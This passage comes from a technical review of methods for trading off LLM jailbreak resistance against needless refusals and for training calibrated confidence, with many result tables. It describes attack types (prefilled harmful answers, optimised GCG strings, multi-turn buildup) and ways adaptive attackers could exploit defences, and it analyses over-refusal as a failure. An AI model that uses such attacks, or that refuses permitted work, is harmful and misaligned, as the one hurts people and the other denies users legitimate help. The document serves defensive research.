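The method that Zhang and colleagues propose trains a small add-on with two aims. One part of the training pushes the model's representation of harmful exchanges away from its original form, so that the model no longer produces them. Harmful examples that closely resemble needlessly refused prompts count for less here, because pushing hard on them would drag their harmless neighbours along. The other part preserves the model's existing refusals, using examples in which the refusal comes only after a few words of a harmful reply. This discourages the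 model from refusing on the strength of the prompt alone. The averages before and after, in per cent, were:

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Over-refusal before | Over-refusal after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 13.7 | 8.6 | 40.3 | 25.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 12.2 | 13.5 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.1 | 17.1 | 15.1 | 14.8 |

Llama improved on both measures, so the released model was not on the Pareto frontier. Mistral became much safer but refused more harmless prompts, and Qwen barely changed. Llama may have had the most room to improve because it started with the most over-refusal. Another defence that Zhang and colleagues tested cut Llama's attack success to 5.5% but raised its over-refusal to 76.0%.

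Part of Llama's gain needs a caveat, because the method computes its weights from 1,000 OR-Bench prompts and OR-Bench is also one of the three over-refusal tests. Over-refusal fell from 65.2% to 39.0% on OR-Bench and from 44.4% to 24.8% on FalseReject, but rose slightly on PHTest, from 11.3% to 12.3%. The improvement therefore carries over to at least one benchmark from another source, FalseReject.

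*LLM-VA*, by a different team (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives almost the opposite diagnosis. The team estimated one direction for a model's decision to answer and another for its judgment that a request is benign, and found the two nearly at right angles. On this account, the model has a usable judgment of harm but doesn't rely on it enough when deciding whether to answer. Ordinary steering makes a model more or less likely to answer every request, so reducing one kind of error increases the other. The team's method calculates small changes to the model's weights that align the two directions, so that whether the model answers depends on its judgment of harm.

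*LLM-VA* reports that its method reduced attack success by 18.50% and over-refusal by 22.00% on average across 12 models. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, rose from 0.56 to 0.77, and the method gave the best F1 score on eight of the 12 models. The edited models kept 95.92% of their general performance. The adjustment depends on where a model starts. Mistral-v0.3-7B, for example, began with 81% attack success and 29% over-refusal, and the method mainly reduced its attack success.

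These results seem to conflict with the claim that models can't distinguish the harmless prompts they refuse from malicious ones. If that were generally true, basing refusals on the model's judgment of harm should have increased needless refusals, but it reduced them. However, the two teams used different prompts, and a model that judges one set of harmless prompts correctly may misjudge a harder set.

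A third explanation is that a few attention heads cause over-refusal. *Mitigating LLM Over-Refusal via Dynamic Semantic Routing Calibration* finds that when a model reads a harmless request, such as how to kill a background process, it pays unusually little attention to the noun that makes the request harmless. Strengthening that attention helped little, but weakening the heads that link such nouns to refusal worked better. The method does this only when the model's first word leans towards refusal. On Llama-3-8B, it scored 0.99 on XSTest and 0.90 for safety, compared with 0.93 and 0.91 for the best method that requires training. The comparison doesn't include the unmodified model, so we can't tell how much the edit reduced safety.

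### Does a shared direction force a trade-off?

It would be easy to conclude from the overlap between directions that the three goals must always compete. The geometry doesn't support that. Suppose that the knowledge-refusal and safety-refusal directions have a cosine similarity of c. An engineer can subtract from the knowledge direction the part that lies along the safety direction:

corrected direction = knowledge direction − c × safety direction

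Steering along the corrected direction moves the activations along the knowledge direction by √(1 − c²) units for every unit of steering, and doesn't move them along the safety direction. With Son and colleagues' values of c, 0.70 to 0.79, the movement is 0.71 to 0.61 units, so an engineer would have to steer about 1.4 to 1.6 times as far to get the same effect on knowledge refusals. Steering along the uncorrected direction changes both behaviours because it includes the part shared with the safety direction.

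In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, moderate increases in steering strength led to sudden losses of safety, and steering harder along a corrected direction might cause a different kind of damage. Later layers also transform the activations in complicated ways, so two directions at right angles in one layer can still affect the same behaviour. Son and colleagues caution that what remains of a direction after removing the shared component is not necessarily a separate causal mechanism.

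The experiments on behaviour are therefore more informative than the geometry, and several of them at least partly separated the goals. Mahmoud and colleagues kept nearly all the benefit of fine-tuning without the loss of refusal. Zhang and colleagues' method made Llama both safer and more helpful, and Son and colleagues removed most of their Llama's needless refusals just by changing the order of training. Gradient methods such as GOAL, which the next section covers, are designed to achieve a similar separation during training. But Mistral's over-refusal rose as attacks on it became less successful, and Xue and colleagues' matched examples never fully removed the drawbacks of safety training. A trade-off may remain once a model has improved as far as it can on both goals, but these models still had considerable room to improve.

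A more direct test would be to steer one model towards truthfulness along two directions, the original one and the same one with the refusal direction subtracted, and measure accuracy, attack success and over-refusal at several strengths of each. If the second direction raised accuracy as much without reducing safety, the coupling in the steering table would come from the crude edit. The test should also record the model's stated confidence, because the experiments in this section measured only refusals, attacks and correct answers, not calibration. Alignment training can damage calibration too, as the section on confidence training explains.

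## Training objectives that weigh safety against needless refusals

### Fixed weights

Developers usually train a model for two goals at once by minimising a weighted sum of two losses, or penalties for errors, as Xue and colleagues did with harmful and harmless prompts. The safety loss has a weight of w and the helpfulness loss a weight of 1 − w, and the developer chooses w before training starts. To find a good trade-off, they can train several models with different weights and compare them. But this search can miss good models, as an invented example with three possible results of training shows:

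| Model | Attack success rate | Over-refusal rate | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 40% | 21% |
| B | 40% | 2% | 21% |
| C | 24% | 24% | 24% |

All three models lie on the Pareto frontier. If training minimises w × attack success + (1 − w) × over-refusal, model C scores 24% for every value of w, while the better of A and B never scores above 21%. No weight therefore leads to C, even though it is the only choice for a developer who needs both rates below 25%. Training with fixed weights can find only models on the parts of the frontier that curve towards zero, and C lies on a part that curves away from it.

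An operator could instead send each prompt to A or B at random. The attack success rate and the needless refusal rate would then both average 21%, which is better than C. This fails against an attacker who can retry, because ten tries have a 99.9% chance of reaching B at least once. The attack success rate then rises back to about 40% or more, and ordinary users still face needless refusals 21% of the time.

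The weight is also hard to interpret. These losses use the log-probabilities of words, not counts of harmful answers and needless refusals. Setting w to 0.9 therefore doesn't penalise a harmful answer nine times as heavily as a needless refusal, and a developer can't copy the penalties from the threshold rule into the training objective.

### A limit on harm

A constrained objective replaces the weight with a limit, d:

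maximise helpfulness, subject to harm ≤ d

The usual way to solve such a problem brings back a weight, called a multiplier and written λ, but lets it change during training:

objective = helpfulness − λ × (harm − d)

new λ = the larger of 0 and λ + step size × (harm − d)

The penalty weight λ grows while the share of harmful responses is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. For example, with a limit of 5% and a step size of 10, λ rises by 0.7 when 12% of responses are harmful and falls by 0.2 when 3% are.

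In the example with three models, a limit of 25% on attack success rules out B and makes C the best remaining choice. Training with the multiplier may still fail to find C, because λ acts as a weight at each step and no weight makes C the best choice. Training can instead swing between A and B as λ rises and falls. The main advantage of the constrained form is that the developer can state the limit in meaningful units, such as the attack success rate.

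Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2024) builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model learns to write responses that people rate highly. People rated helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so that training could maximise helpfulness while keeping harmfulness below a limit.

Later results for Safe RLHF are poor. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, ran its official scripts on Llama-3-8B. Attack success on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, rose from 7.5% to 41.3%, and the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 96.2% to 52.6%. However, this was a rival team's run on a model that its publisher had already safety-trained, so it is weak evidence of how well Safe RLHF works on a model without such training.

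Niu and colleagues also reverse the constraint, making the model as safe as possible while keeping its general performance within a small tolerance of the original model's. Neither version explicitly accounts for over-refusal. Average performance on ordinary tasks hardly changes when a model starts refusing the few harmless prompts that sound dangerous, so a developer who cares about those prompts has to give them their own limit or loss term.

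### W-DOOR: refusing and unlearning

Many developers train models with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. For safety, the preferred response is a refusal and the other is a harmful answer. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization*, argue that DPO stops teaching the refusal too early. Let r be the probability of a response now divided by its probability before training. DPO scales each training step by

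r_harmful^β / (r_safe^β + r_harmful^β)

where β is a setting, 0.5 in their experiments. At the start both ratios are 1 and the scale is 0.5. If training makes the harmful answer 100 times less likely and leaves the refusal exactly where it was, the scale drops to 0.09. DPO then has little further effect, although the model is no more likely to refuse than before. The lost probability may have gone to some third response, which could also be harmful.

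Zhao and colleagues' alternative, DOOR, trains the two behaviours separately:

DOOR loss = −log P(refusal | prompt and the start of a harmful answer) − (2/β) × log σ(−β × log r_harmful)

The left-hand term trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer, and this effect doesn't weaken as the harmful answer becomes rarer. The right-hand term, in which σ is an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1, trains the model to unlearn the harmful answer. The weighted version, W-DOOR, also gives more weight to words that matter for refusing, such as "cannot". It finds them by comparing a model trained with DPO to the original model. With the published setting, a word that is 32 times as likely under the DPO model as under the original gets a weight of 32^(1/5), or 2.

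The total loss is a sum with fixed weights of 0.2 for the safety part and 0.8 for ordinary instructions. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B on 400 harmful prompts and 400 harmless ones from Alpaca. The results for Llama, in per cent, cover three kinds of attack: inserting the start of a harmful answer, adding an optimised string to the prompt (GCG), and building up to a request over several turns.

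| Training | Inserted start | Optimised string | Several turns | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 30.7 | 52.1 | 40.9 |
| Plain training on refusals | 7.1 | 14.3 | 51.1 | 39.6 |
| DPO | 21.0 | 13.3 | 52.1 | 45.6 |
| DOOR | 5.5 | 9.3 | 48.9 | 40.7 |
| W-DOOR | 3.4 | 9.3 | 44.7 | 44.0 |
| Representation Rerouting | 33.8 | 4.5 | 21.3 | 40.4 |

DOOR made Llama much harder to attack without adding needless refusals. Adding the word weights made Llama slightly safer still, but raised over-refusal by 3.3 points in both Llama and Gemma. The weights also cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Gemma from 52.5% to 34.7%. An operator who worries mostly about needless refusals might reasonably prefer the unweighted version.

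W-DOOR's clearest advantage is against inserted starts, the attack its training imitates. Representation Rerouting, an earlier method that disrupts a model's activations on harmful content, did better against the other two attacks. The comparison is also imperfect because Representation Rerouting's training data included XSTest, the benchmark that supplies the harmless prompts. The optimised strings came from attacks on the original models, so an attacker who optimised them against a W-DOOR-trained model could succeed more often.

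The refusal rates may include some correct refusals of unsafe prompts. Zhao and colleagues describe the test as 350 safe queries from XSTest, but XSTest has only 250 safe prompts, alongside 200 unsafe ones. If the test included some of the unsafe prompts, that could help explain why the released Llama-3-8B refuses 40.9% of its queries but only 26.4% in Son and colleagues' test.

When Gemma was trained with W-DOOR, over-refusal and attack success both fell over ten passes through the data. Most of the safety gain came in the first pass, but a developer who stopped there would have seen a worse trade-off than the method eventually gives.

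In Niu and colleagues' rerun, W-DOOR cut the success rate of HarmBench attacks on Qwen2.5-7B from 13.8% to 0.5%, but the model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 81.7% to 57.9%. Llama lost only about four points on the same problems, so the fixed weight of 0.8 on ordinary instructions evidently protects some models' abilities better than others'. Zhao and colleagues did not measure the calibration of either harm scores or the model's confidence in its answers.

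### LATPC: training against altered activations

Attackers can word a harmful request in many ways, but successful jailbreaks often make the model's activations look like those for a harmless request. *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes LATPC, a method that trains on this effect directly, so the developer doesn't have to collect every wording.

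They compute a refusal direction and keep the dimensions in which the difference between harmful and harmless prompts is most consistent. During training, they subtract the average difference in those dimensions from the activations for each harmful prompt, and train the model to refuse anyway:

altered activations = activations − strength × average difference in the selected dimensions

The loss is again a weighted sum of the error on these altered harmful prompts and the error on general text. The 10,000 main training prompts are half harmful and half harmless. Training also uses 128 prompts from OR-Bench to limit over-refusal.

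This training makes the model refuse many more harmless prompts, so LATPC applies a correction when the model is in use. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability P that a prompt is one of those that sound harmful but aren't. If P exceeds a threshold P₀ close to zero, the system moves the activations towards the harmless side until P equals P₀. The distance is

δ = (logit(P₀) − classifier score) / length of the classifier's weight vector

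where logit(P) is log(P / (1 − P)), and a negative δ means a move towards the harmless side. For example, if P is 0.8, P₀ is 0.01 and the weight vector has length 2, the shift is (−4.60 − 1.39) / 2, or about −3.0.

Yi and colleagues tested the correction with Adaptive Attack, which searches at random for a prompt template that works. Despite its name, the attack doesn't exploit knowledge of the correction, because it predates LATPC. They measured over-refusal on 130 OR-Bench prompts. All rates are in per cent.

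| Model | Attack success, undefended | After training | With correction | Over-refusal, undefended | After training | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 91.8 | 67.9 | 13.8 | 10.0 | 52.3 | 36.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 94.3 | 10.7 | 26.4 | 22.5 | 83.1 | 45.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 24.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 48.5 | 33.1 |

The correction removed much of the over-refusal that the training had caused, but all three models still refused at least twice as many harmless prompts as they had before the training. Another table in the same paper gives Llama's final over-refusal as 26.2%, not 36.2%, with no explanation for the difference.

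On Mistral, the correction more than doubled attack success. Yi and colleagues say that it preserves safe behaviour on harmful prompts, but its design doesn't guarantee this. The classifier learns to separate prompts that only sound harmful from plainly harmless ones, and its training data contains no harmful prompts. If a harmful prompt resembles those that only sound harmful, the correction will also push it towards the harmless side. An adaptive attacker could deliberately write such prompts.

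Llama's result is stranger, because moving activations towards the harmless side made attacks fail much more often. Perhaps any shift of that size disrupts a precisely tuned attack prompt. Applying random shifts of the same size would test this.

LATPC's gains also depend on the test set. On HarmBench, the template search succeeded against the defended Llama 13.8% of the time, but on AdvBench it succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 76% against the undefended model. Yi and colleagues claim a 13% reduction on AdvBench over the best rival, but their own table lists a lower rate, 61%, for a rival defence, DRO. The "calibration" in their title refers to adjusting refusals. Their classifier outputs probabilities and is close to 90% accurate, but they did not measure its calibration.

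### Competing rewards: harmful reasoning, safe answers

Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, but Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, found little sign that this helps a model tell dangerous requests from requests that only sound dangerous. They gave 1,000 harmful prompts to four open reasoning models, including Qwen3-4B and GPT-OSS-20B. The models rarely considered how they might comply, and when they did, their answers tended to be harmful as well. Kim and Kumar conclude that the reasoning often just confirms a decision the model has already made. Because the prompts were plainly harmful, the test is only indirect evidence about needless refusals.

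Their remedy is to reward a model for thinking through the harmful reading of a request and then answering safely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes eight responses to each prompt, and training favours those with above-average rewards. On harmful prompts, the reasoning earns a reward equal to its harmfulness, capped at 0.3, and the answer earns 1 minus its harmfulness. OpenAI's Moderation API, used as a guard classifier, measures the harmfulness of both. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general quality score and a check by GPT-5-mini that the model hasn't refused.

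Adding the reasoning and answer rewards together does not work. If one response scores 0.3 for reasoning and 0.5 for its answer, and another scores 0 and 0.8, both total 0.8. Training then rewards them equally, even though the first has better reasoning and the second a better answer. When Kim and Kumar used such a total, answers quickly became safe, but the reasoning grew steadily more harmful. The problem spread to harmless prompts, where it made answers less helpful. When they skipped responses whose answers were already fully safe, the reasoning became less harmful instead.

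The version that worked gives each part of the response its own reward. The training algorithm compares reasoning only with reasoning and answers only with answers:

reward for words in the reasoning = min(harmfulness of the reasoning, 0.3)

reward for words in the answer = 1 − harmfulness of the answer

The resulting model, SEAR-1.5B, has 1.5 billion parameters. Kim and Kumar measured its safety as the share of HarmBench prompts on which two automated attacks failed, and its compliance as the share of harmless prompts it didn't refuse in XSTest, FalseReject and Fortress, which covers subjects such as chemical and biological weapons. They combine the two shares in a quadratic mean:

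score = √((safety² + compliance²) / 2)

SEAR-1.5B scored 0.930. A model trained on the same data with the usual reward for the answer alone scored 0.892, and one trained on the combined total scored 0.910. TARS-7B, an earlier model more than four times as large, scored 0.909.

The quadratic mean is an odd choice for measuring a trade-off, because it scores unbalanced results higher than balanced ones with the same average. A model that misses 7% of attacks and refuses 7% of harmless prompts scores 0.93, but so does one that stops every attack and refuses almost 15% of harmless prompts. A model that refuses everything still scores 0.71. The two rates appear separately only as points on a plot, so readers can't tell from the scores how much of the gain came from fewer refusals. Kim and Kumar also averaged the weights of four training runs into one model per method, which makes the comparison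 fair but leaves no measure of how much of a 0.02 gap could be due to chance.

SEAR also gave safer answers when an attacker replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text. On ClearHarm, a set of clearly harmful requests, its answers averaged a safety score of 0.901, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded for its answers alone and 0.752 for the much larger Qwen3-32B. Training on the combined total instead of separate rewards did almost as well, at 0.894. The Moderation API graded these answers and had also supplied the training reward, so the three models trained on its scores had an advantage over Qwen3-32B.

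More seriously, all these tests grade only the final answer. A model that has learned to plan a crime before declining to help may put the useful details in its reasoning. Its operator then has to hide or screen that reasoning, and anyone who runs an open copy can read it. Kim and Kumar did not measure calibration. The moderation scores serve only as rewards, and the objective does not train the model to state how likely a request is to be harmful.

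### Safe completions

Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, rewards the model for how safe and how helpful its output is. This allows for responses between full compliance and refusal. Conventional refusal training instead sorts prompts into harmful and harmless, then rewards the model for refusing the harmful ones and answering the rest.

The difference matters most for requests that could have either purpose, such as a question about how much current it takes to ignite a certain material. Suppose that a grader scores three possible responses from 0 to 1 on safety and helpfulness, and that the reward is the product of the scores:

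| Response | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures and a procedure | 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.30 |
| Refusal | 1.00 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| General principles and safety standards | 0.95 | 0.6 | 0.57 |

Conventional training teaches the model to give one of the first two responses, depending on how someone labelled the prompt. Using the product as the reward teaches it to give the general answer. If the request were plainly malicious, any useful answer would get a safety score near zero, and a refusal that points to a harmless alternative would get the highest reward.

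The model no longer has to guess the user's intention correctly, and wrong guesses often cause needless refusals. But the grader has to recognise partial help that is still dangerous, and an attacker might split a task into questions that each get a safe-looking answer. Over-refusal is also harder to measure, because a partial refusal may be the best response available, yet XSTest counts it as an error. The product of the two scores does not reward calibration.

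### When gradients conflict

All these objectives eventually produce gradients. The gradient of a loss is a list of numbers, one for each adjustable weight in the model, and a small step against it lowers that loss as fast as possible. When two losses have different gradients, the training algorithm has to combine them into a single step. If the step is small, each loss falls in proportion to

progress = gradient of that loss · combined gradient

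where the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. This is first-order progress, because it ignores the curvature of the loss.

Suppose a model has only two adjustable weights. Its safety gradient is (1, 0), and its over-refusal gradient, which comes from harmless prompts the model should answer, is (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so a step that helps one goal harms the other. Mahmoud and colleagues used projection to protect refusal during fine-tuning, and it can also remove this conflict. Subtracting the part of the over-refusal gradient that lies along the safety gradient leaves (0, 0.8).

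| How the gradients combine | Combined gradient | Progress on safety | Progress on over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.4, 0.8) | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Project the over-refusal gradient, then add | (1, 0.8) | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| Project the safety gradient, then add | (0.04, 1.28) | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| Project both, then add | (0.64, 1.28) | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The choice of projection determines which goal loses progress when the two conflict. Projecting the over-refusal gradient gives safety all the progress it would make alone and leaves almost none for over-refusal. Projecting both gradients produces an update in the same direction as the plain sum, but 1.6 times as long. It looks like the best of the four options only because of that extra length, which a developer could also get by raising the learning rate.

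### GOAL: projecting the over-refusal gradient

GOAL, from *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models*, projects the over-refusal gradient to reduce over-refusal, although by the reasoning above this projection should favour safety. It can work because the gradients it deals with don't conflict in the way the example assumes.

Refusals are repetitive, so the gradients from harmful prompts resemble one another and concentrate in a few directions. In Llama-2-7B, gradients for answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous partly share these directions, and gradients for refusing the same prompts share them even more. A training step towards answering these prompts can therefore also make a refusal more likely.

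Suppose that for one such prompt, the gradient for answering is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for refusing is (1, 0). A step along the gradient for answering makes 1.00 of progress on the answer and 0.60 on the refusal, and the difference is a net gain of 0.40. GOAL's projection removes the step's first component, which reduces progress on the answer to 0.64 and progress on the refusal to zero, so the net gain rises to 0.64. If the gradient for answering were (−0.6, 0.8), as in the table, the projection would cut the net gain from 1.60 to 0.64. The projection helps only when learning to answer also pushes the model towards refusing.

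GOAL works in four steps:

1. It computes a separate gradient for each harmful training example.
2. It uses singular value decomposition, a standard way to find the main directions in a set of vectors, to extract the ten strongest. These form the refusal subspace.
3. During training, it removes from each over-refusal gradient the part that lies in this subspace. Gradients from harmful and ordinary harmless prompts stay as they are.
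4. It adds a contrastive loss, with a weight of 0.1, which pushes the final-layer activations for harmful prompts away from those for harmless prompts that sound harmful.

GOAL leaves the gradients from harmful examples unchanged, so those examples still push the model towards refusal. It only stops the over-refusal examples from adding to that push. The paper considers reducing the gradients from harmful examples too, but rejects this because it could weaken safety.

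The training set has just 500 prompts: 200 harmful, 200 ordinary and 100 of the kind that models needlessly refuse. The tests use Gemma-7B and two sizes of Llama-2, all released by early 2024, so they don't show how GOAL would work on current models. The results for Llama-2-7B, in per cent, are:

| Training | OR-Bench-Hard refused | XSTest refused | OKTest refused | CoCoNot refused | Unsafe responses |
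|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5 | 20.0 | 24.0 | 28.0 | 0.2 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 34.0 | 10.2 | 7.7 | 11.9 | 2.1 |
| Projection only | 28.1 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 11.1 | 1.9 |
| Contrastive loss only | 31.1 | 9.3 | 6.3 | 11.6 | 1.6 |
| GOAL | 23.0 | 4.9 | 3.0 | 9.8 | 1.4 |

Most of the improvement comes from the data, since plain fine-tuning accounts for almost four-fifths of the drop in refusals on OR-Bench-Hard. The projection and the contrastive loss account for the rest. The method matters more for Gemma, where plain fine-tuning raised refusals on the same benchmark from 37.8% to 41.9% and GOAL lowered them to 29.9%. The training set included nothing from OKTest or CoCoNot, so the gains on those benchmarks aren't just due to having seen similar prompts.

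GOAL's effect on safety is less certain. The table shows that it raised the share of unsafe responses to harmful prompts, drawn from four benchmarks, from 0.2% to 1.4%, a smaller increase than plain fine-tuning caused. The main experiments report safety scores rather than jailbreak success rates, so they can't rule out that a model trained to answer alarming prompts more often is easier to jailbreak. The scores don't cover calibration either.

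### Projecting the safety gradient, and correcting both

Niu and colleagues make the opposite choice from GOAL and restrict the safety gradient so that it can't disturb the model's behaviour on general tasks. Their method, null-space policy optimisation, records the inputs K to a layer for 1,000 examples of common sense, mathematics and code, and allows only weight changes Δ for which ΔK = 0. The layer's output on those inputs then stays the same, because (W + Δ)K = WK, where W is the layer's original weights. In practice, the method also allows changes that have a very small effect. The attack success rate against Llama-3-8B on HarmBench fell from 7.5% to 0.2%, while the model's score on school mathematics problems stayed at about 76%. Recording more general examples leaves fewer directions for safety training, and Niu and colleagues found that the model then became less safe. The method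 also protects behaviour only on the kinds of prompts they recorded. Mathematics and code contain few harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the main experiments include no over-refusal benchmark and no measure of calibration.

The method in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) protects neither goal completely. It starts from the developer's weighted sum and adds a correction that favours whichever goal is doing worse. With the gradients in the table and weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for over-refusal, the weighted sum gives progress of 0.68 on safety but −0.28 on over-refusal, so over-refusal gets worse. A strong correction, set at 0.9 on a scale that stops just short of 1, brings both to 0.35. Both goals now improve, but the developer wanted safety to count for more. The method therefore caps each gradient's share of the correction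 at its original weight, which gives 0.57 on safety and 0.28 on over-refusal.

Chen and colleagues prove that, under standard smoothness assumptions, any point where this training settles is Pareto critical, meaning no small step would make first-order progress on every goal at once. This is weaker than being on the Pareto frontier, because a large change might still improve every goal. Any such point is also a critical point of the ordinary weighted loss, so the correction changes the path training takes but not the set of points where it can stop. They report better trade-offs than existing methods on summarisation and safety tasks with Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models. Their losses compare pairs of responses and include no term for calibration. A developer could add calibration as a third objective, with its own gradient and weight, provided the model outputs a probability that can be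 scored during training.

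## Training a model to state calibrated confidence

A model can be trained for calibration once it states a probability that can be scored. In most of this work, the model states how likely its answer is to be correct. This probability matters for refusing questions the model can't answer reliably, but it doesn't indicate whether answering would do harm.

### Calibration after alignment training

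Early evidence on whether alignment training harms calibration depended on how researchers measured the model's confidence. They can take the probability that a model gives to the words of its answer, or ask the model to state its confidence as a number. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews this work. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their word probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was still too high.

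Newer studies measure confidence after a different kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The reward is 1 for an answer that matches the answer key and 0 for any other, so the model is not penalised for wild guesses and has no incentive to admit doubt. Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) trained Qwen3-8B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics. Both teams measured stated confidence on questions like those in training and on questions about other subjects.

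| Model | Test questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Similar | 39.7 | 63.0 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Other subjects | 53.3 | 53.9 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-8B | Similar | 55.6 | 66.6 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Qwen3-8B | Other subjects | 51.4 | 47.2 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Llama-8B | Similar | 33.2 | 59.5 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Llama-8B | Other subjects | 46.0 | 40.5 | 0.44 | 0.53 |

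Calibration seems to have improved on familiar subjects but got worse on others. The improvement for Qwen2.5-7B is misleading. Its expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA fell only because accuracy rose more than confidence. Before training, the model's average confidence was at most about 93%, since average confidence can't differ from accuracy by more than the ECE. After training, it was practically 100%. The model got 37% of the questions wrong, and its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, as they would be if it stated 100% confidence in every answer.

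The method of extracting confidence still matters. For the same trained model, word probabilities and stated confidence both had an ECE of about 0.36, but word probabilities were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.72. For stated confidence it was 0.50, no better than guessing. The model had some information about which answers were doubtful that its stated confidence didn't reflect.

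These experiments rewarded correct answers, not refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show what safety training does to calibration.

### RLCR: a reward for honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy is RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and training subtracts a Brier penalty from the usual reward:

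reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. When q is 0.8, a right answer scores 0.96 and a wrong one scores −0.64. When q is 1, a right answer scores 1, but a wrong one scores −1.

Suppose that an answer has probability p of being right. Then

expected reward = p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

Only the last term depends on q, and it is zero when q equals p, so the model does best by reporting its true chance of being right. It then earns p² on average. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. If one answer has a 70% chance of being right and another has a 40% chance, reporting those chances earns an average of 0.49 for the first and 0.16 for the second. Reporting 100% confidence in the first answer earns an average of only 0.40.

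The reward for correctness is essential because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Damani and colleagues show that the reward for correctness prevents this only if the penalty is bounded. The logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, is unbounded. If it replaced the Brier penalty, a model that gave an answer with a 60% chance of being right and stated 60% confidence would earn about −0.07 on average, less than the 0 it would earn for a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

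The balance between the two terms also matters. If a developer halved the reward for correctness, the expected reward for answering honestly would become p² − p/2, which is negative whenever p is below one half. The model would then score higher by deliberately giving a wrong answer to any question it was more likely than not to get wrong.

In all these formulas, p is the chance that the grader accepts the answer. Damani and colleagues graded HotpotQA by exact string match, which can reject a correct answer that is worded differently. A model trained with such a grader learns to predict whether the grader will accept its answer, which is usually but not always the same as whether the answer is correct.

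### How well RLCR worked

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two-thirds of these to include questions the model couldn't answer reliably. They trained other copies of the model on 15,000 mathematics problems. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and then its confidence. For one comparison, they trained a second model of the same size as a classifier to predict whether the RLVR model's answers were right.

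| Training data | Method | Accuracy, similar questions (%) | ECE, similar questions | Accuracy, other subjects (%) | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | RLVR | 63.0 | 0.37 | 53.9 | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | RLVR and classifier | 63.0 | 0.07 | 53.9 | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA | RLCR | 62.1 | 0.03 | 56.2 | 0.21 |
| Mathematics | RLVR | 72.9 | 0.26 | 52.5 | 0.49 |
| Mathematics | RLVR and classifier | 72.9 | 0.10 | 52.5 | 0.33 |
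| Mathematics | RLCR | 72.7 | 0.10 | 50.9 | 0.25 |

On familiar questions, RLCR greatly improved calibration and lowered accuracy by less than one point. It matched or beat the classifier, which requires running a second large model. But the classifier was better at picking out wrong answers in mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67 for RLCR.

On other subjects, RLCR did much better than RLVR but was still far from calibrated. A model that gave 50% confidence every time would have a Brier score of 0.25. RLCR scored 0.21 after training on HotpotQA but 0.28 after training on mathematics, so an operator would have been better off ignoring the second model's confidence outside mathematics. Both RLCR and RLVR also tended to give incompatible answers to the same unfamiliar question with confidences that added up to more than 100%, though RLCR did so less.

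Damani and colleagues tried to improve the mathematics model by first showing it 500 analyses of uncertainty written by DeepSeek-R1. This lowered its ECE on other subjects to 0.18, the best of the versions compared, but its accuracy there fell to 43.8%, below the 47.8% it had before any training.

Most of RLCR's gain comes from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyse its doubts. When Damani and colleagues asked the RLVR model for the same analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09 and its responses were less than half as long. An operator who needs quick answers could therefore drop the analysis and keep most of the benefit.

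### Calibration-aware reinforcement learning

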